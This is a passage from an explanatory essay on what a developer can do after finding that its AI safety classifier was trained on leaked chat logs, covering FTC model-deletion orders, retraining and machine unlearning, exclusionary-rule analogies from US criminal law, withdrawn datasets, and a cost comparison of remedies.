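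Redacting the texts is much less effective here than it looks. Even if the developer removes every name and address from the 1,000 texts, the original database is still online, so anyone with a copy can search for a phrase from a redacted text and find its author. The EDPB tells regulators to consider what additional information might allow identification, and here the original database provides it for every text. A thorough paraphrase with changed details would protect people better.

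A person who objects to strangers holding her messages should be largely satisfied if the file is deleted and the model is truly anonymous. These measures don't address the objection that the developer is profiting from a burglary, because the classifier is as useful to the developer as before.

### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used a remedy that addresses the profit directly. In 2019 it ordered the deletion of algorithms derived from the Facebook data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" wrongly held user data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Everalbum had ninety days to destroy them, whether or not they retained any individual face.

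Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* reports that the company had allegedly turned on face recognition by default and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the order a "course correction" because the agency had refused to let the company keep what it had gained from this conduct.

The agency applied the remedy again in 2022 to WW, formerly Weight Watchers. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) explains that WW's Kurbo app, marketed to children as young as eight, had allegedly collected their data without their parents' consent. CyberScoop counted five such cases from 2019 up to the agency's settlements with Amazon. One of those settlements required Amazon's Ring camera business to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

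The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was instead based mainly on what the company's face-recognition system did to people in its shops. The system had wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed or confronted some of them. The FTC banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. A safety classifier that keeps mistaking victims of hacking for hackers could deserve deletion for the same reason, even if every training text came from a paid volunteer.

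In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, without telling the users and in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, and Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai then deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. Clarifai was in roughly the position of the developer who trusted the broker. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. OkCupid paid no fine. But Clarifai had held the data for twelve years, and deleting a model doesn't take away the money its owner has already made from it.

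US developers may face fewer orders to delete data and algorithms in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people regard such deletion as among "the more extreme measures". Deleting a photo app's algorithms mostly harms the company, but deleting a safety classifier also puts the next attacker's targets at risk. That is a good reason to allow time for a replacement, as the Everalbum order did, but a much weaker reason to let the developer keep the tainted version permanently.

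### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove a text's influence is to retrain without it, from a starting point that was never trained on it. For a probe, this takes minutes. For a classifier built on a language model, the developer can usually go back to the base model and repeat only the last stage of training, which takes far less computation than retraining a chatbot.

Good record-keeping further reduces the computing needed to remove data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model that used it. If the developer had split the 50,000 texts into ten parts and kept all the broker's texts in one, it would retrain only one of the ten models. If it had shuffled the texts first, every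 part would almost certainly contain some leaked texts, and it would have to retrain all ten.

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain texts, but the results are less reliable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models still retained an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget. That rose to 83% when the team stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, because the methods had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

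Unlearning can also weaken a safety classifier. One crude method reverses the training step, pushing the weights away from the answer the model learned from a text. The classifier learned from the leaked texts that certain attacks are harmful, so reversing that step would train it to let them through. The developer wants it to forget the people in the texts but still recognise the attacks. Retraining with replacement examples does this more dependably.

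### Reaching the same result honestly

American criminal courts have dealt with a similar problem for a century. If the police search a house illegally, the court usually excludes what they find and any further evidence it leads them to. Lawyers call this further evidence the fruit of the poisonous tree. The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions, each of which has a counterpart for training data.

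Under the independent-source exception, courts admit evidence that the police also obtained lawfully and independently of an illegal search. In Murray v. United States (1988), federal agents entered a warehouse without a warrant, saw bales of marijuana, and only then applied for a warrant, without mentioning the entry. The Court held that the bales were admissible if what the agents had seen affected neither their decision to apply nor the judge's decision to grant the warrant. A developer could meet this standard by hiring testers who have never had access to the leaked logs. The developer would fail to meet it if an engineer who had read the logs told the testers which tricks to try.

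Inevitable discovery covers evidence that the police would have found anyway. In Nix v. Williams (1984), a detective improperly persuaded a murder suspect to lead officers to a child's body. The Court admitted the evidence because about 200 volunteers were already searching the area and would soon have found her. Developers often say that they could have got the same attacks from paid testers. The search in Nix was already under way, whereas Anthropic argued only that it might have borrowed books, and Alsup gave it no credit for that. A developer has a fair claim if it had a signed red-teaming contract with a delivery date, but not if it merely could have signed one.

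Attenuation applies when the link between the illegality and the evidence has become very weak. In Wong Sun v. United States (1963), one defendant went home after an unlawful arrest, returned voluntarily several days later and confessed, and the Court allowed the confession. In Brown v. Illinois (1975), the Court listed what courts should weigh: how much time has passed, what has happened in between, and how deliberate and flagrant the misconduct was.

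The passage of time is therefore only one consideration, and it seems weak by itself. Being twelve years old didn't make Clarifai's models acceptable. Time limits on lawsuits exist largely because evidence decays and people need certainty, so they don't show that the wrong has gone away. Time matters more when circumstances change as it passes. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that claims to land taken long ago can fade as people build their lives around the new arrangement. A leaked chat log might similarly become less sensitive once the addresses are out of date and developers have fixed the weaknesses its jailbreaks exploited, though it would also be much less useful for training by then.

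The analogy has a limit that helps innocent developers. Courts exclude evidence mainly to discourage the police from breaking the law. In Burdeau v. McDowell (1921), the Supreme Court decided that the Constitution doesn't require a court to exclude papers that a private burglar stole and handed to the authorities, if the authorities had no part in the theft. There is little to deter in a buyer who was deceived, but more in one who asked no questions or who goes back to the same broker.

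### Synthetic copies and the lineage proposal

A developer might instead have a model rewrite each leaked text as a new example and then delete the originals. This can protect people well, since the new text need not contain anyone's words or details. It does less to address how the data was obtained. If the new examples are useful because of what the leaked texts revealed, the developer still benefits from the theft.

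Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, address this problem for copyright. A company trains a model on pirated books, has it write a large synthetic dataset, filters out anything that looks copied and trains a second model on the rest. After a few rounds, no author can show that the latest model contains her work. They propose that courts borrow the poisonous-tree doctrine, in these steps:

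1. A court finds that a company infringed copyright in training a model, and that fair use does not excuse it.
2. Someone shows that a later model is "principally derived" from that one, for instance because it started from the same weights or learned largely from the first model's output.
3. The court then presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
4. The developer can do this by documenting a clean and independent lineage, or by showing that it has rebuilt the model or made it unlearn the material.
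5. If the developer fails, the court chooses a proportionate remedy. This could be a royalty, a ban on the affected component or, in exceptional cases, destruction of the model.

They shift the burden to the developer because only the developer has the training records. They would accept fingerprinted lists of the training data, licences, and a record of which model started from which. They are cautious about purely technical evidence of unlearning. Attacks that try to recover training data make errors, so their results should only supplement the documents.

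Mukherjee and Chang expect critics to object mainly that the rule would discourage innovation and undercut fair use. They answer that the presumption arises only after a court has rejected a fair-use defence, and that companies will find lawful inputs once unlawful ones become expensive, as music services did after Napster. They also discuss the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who has warned that a strict poisonous-tree rule in intellectual property could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. A safety classifier trained on a few tainted examples could well be such a product.

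The test's result is uncertain for the 1,000 leaked texts. They are only 2% of the training set, so the classifier is hardly principally derived from them. But Mukherjee and Chang also count qualitative importance, and the leak may have supplied the only examples of some kind of attack. The proposal would seldom apply to such a case anyway, because it requires a court to have found copyright infringement first, and the main wrong in a chat leak is the violation of privacy. Its more useful idea is that whoever has the records should have to produce them.

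A head-start injunction, one of the suggested remedies, bars a company from using a model for as long as honest development would have taken. This would work badly for a safety classifier. If honest development would have required another two months of red-teaming, the developer would have to switch its classifier off for two months, and attackers would benefit most. Making the developer pay what the two-month head start was worth would be better.

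### Why withdrawn datasets keep circulating

Cleaning one developer's classifier does not affect other copies of the data it was trained on. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image classifiers, after Birhane and Prabhu found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. Its creators asked people to delete their copies, but nobody could enforce the request. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two much smaller collections drawn from it, remained standard tests in the field.

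In *Large Image Datasets* (2021), Birhane and Prabhu compare models trained on such collections to jewellery made with blood diamonds, which armed groups sell to pay for wars. They argue that the taint passes to everything people build with the model, even harmless-looking computer-generated art. The comparison is apt in that neither a finished ring nor a model's weights show where the material came from. It fails in that a jeweller who buys a blood diamond sends money to the people who committed the wrong, while someone who downloads a free dataset usually pays nobody. The objection to the download has to rest on something else, such as concern for the people in the pictures.

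The diamond trade introduced certificates of origin, and the developer's experience with the broker shows that their reliability depends heavily on who issues them. Data is also harder to police than diamonds, because a seller still has the original after selling a copy.

Researchers keep using withdrawn data because they need to compare new results with old ones, and often because they are working from a derived version under another name. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan showed in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) that researchers went on using copies and derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photos of some 100,000 people, after Microsoft withdrew it in 2019. A developer can at least record a fingerprint and the source of every training text, so that it can find the affected items when somebody announces a withdrawal. Dataset makers could help by asking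 users to register, so that they know whom to notify.

### Comparing the options for the 50,000 texts

The developer has found the 1,000 leaked texts and must decide what to do about them. The figures below are based on 10,000 attempted attacks a month and on the earlier assumptions that the leaked logs cut the attack success rate from 4.4% to 3% and that paid red-teaming would have cut it to 3.2%.

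| Option | Successful attacks a month | Main cost to the developer | What the classifier has still learned from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the classifier as it is | 300 | None | Everything |
| Keep it and pay | 300 | $120,000, its whole gain | Everything |
| Redact the texts and retrain | About 300, if names and addresses taught it nothing useful | Editing and computing | The authors' wording and tactics |
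| Retrain without the texts | Up to 440 | Computing | Nothing |
| Retrain with paid replacements | 320 | $100,000 and computing | Nothing, if the testers never had access to the leak |

Redaction also requires retraining, because editing a file doesn't change weights already trained on it. Since the developer has to retrain anyway, redaction saves only the cost of replacement texts.

The figure of 440 is probably much too high. If the leaked texts resemble the other 49,000, shrinking the training set from 50,000 examples to 49,000 should increase error by only about 0.00007, according to Wu and Wei's formula for a 72-billion-parameter model. The increase could be much larger if the leak contained a kind of attack found nowhere else in the set.

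The developer can measure the loss, but a careless comparison would not detect it. Suppose it tries 10,000 attacks from clean sources on each classifier, and 300 get past the old one and 320 get past the new one, which uses paid replacements. A gap of 20 is smaller than the random variation between two separate samples of 10,000. The developer should use the same attacks on both classifiers and count only those where the results differ. If 270 attacks beat both classifiers, 30 beat only the old one and 50 beat only the new one, a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Training each version several times would show how much of the gap comes from random variation in training.

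On these figures, paid replacements are the best choice. They cost less than giving up the whole gain and bring the classifier back to within 20 attacks a month of its old performance. The developer could reasonably keep the old classifier running until the new one is ready, since switching it off would help nobody who appears in the logs, but the developer would still owe something for what it had already gained. A developer that couldn't afford $100,000 could retrain without the texts, measure the loss, and use only public descriptions to write its own examples of any kind of attack the new classifier misses.

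### Matching remedies to objections

The remedies answer different complaints, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Remedy | Complaint it can answer | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Later consent | The developer had no permission, but only for those who agree | Look for a dated reply covering each text |
| Payment | The developer profited from a theft | Inspect its accounts and the victims' receipts |
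| Acknowledgement | The developer hid the origin or treated it as acceptable | Compare the statement with the list of training sources |
| Redaction | Using the texts exposes people again | Try to match the redacted texts with the leaked originals |
| Deleting the file only | Strangers hold private messages | Search storage and backups, and try to extract messages from the model |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights still contain personal details | Compare the model with one that never had the texts |
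| Retraining without the texts | The weights contain personal details, and the developer goes on benefiting | Check fingerprints of the training data and repeat the training |
| Synthetic copies | The training set contains people's own words | Search for shared phrases and ask for a record of the seeds |
| Independent source | The developer goes on benefiting from the theft | Check contracts, dates and who had access to the leak |
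| Lapse of time | None by itself | Ask what else has changed |

Several checks require the leaked file, which the developer should no longer have. An outside custodian, like those that handle abuse images, could run these checks and return only the results.

None of the listed remedies makes it lawful to train on images of child sexual abuse, and a developer who deletes the images and retrains has still possessed them. A developer also cannot undo the fact that the intruder has read the logs, as perhaps have the broker, its other customers and some of the developer's own staff. Retraining does not help people whom the old classifier wrongly blocked.

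The remedies are least effective against a developer that knew about the theft from the start. If it could use stolen logs for a year and then escape blame by retraining, it would have a strong incentive to take the data. Courts applying Brown v. Illinois consider how flagrant the misconduct was, and regulators could do the same. They could give a deceived buyer that reports the problem promptly time to replace its classifier, and make a buyer that knowingly used the logs give up its gain and pay a penalty.
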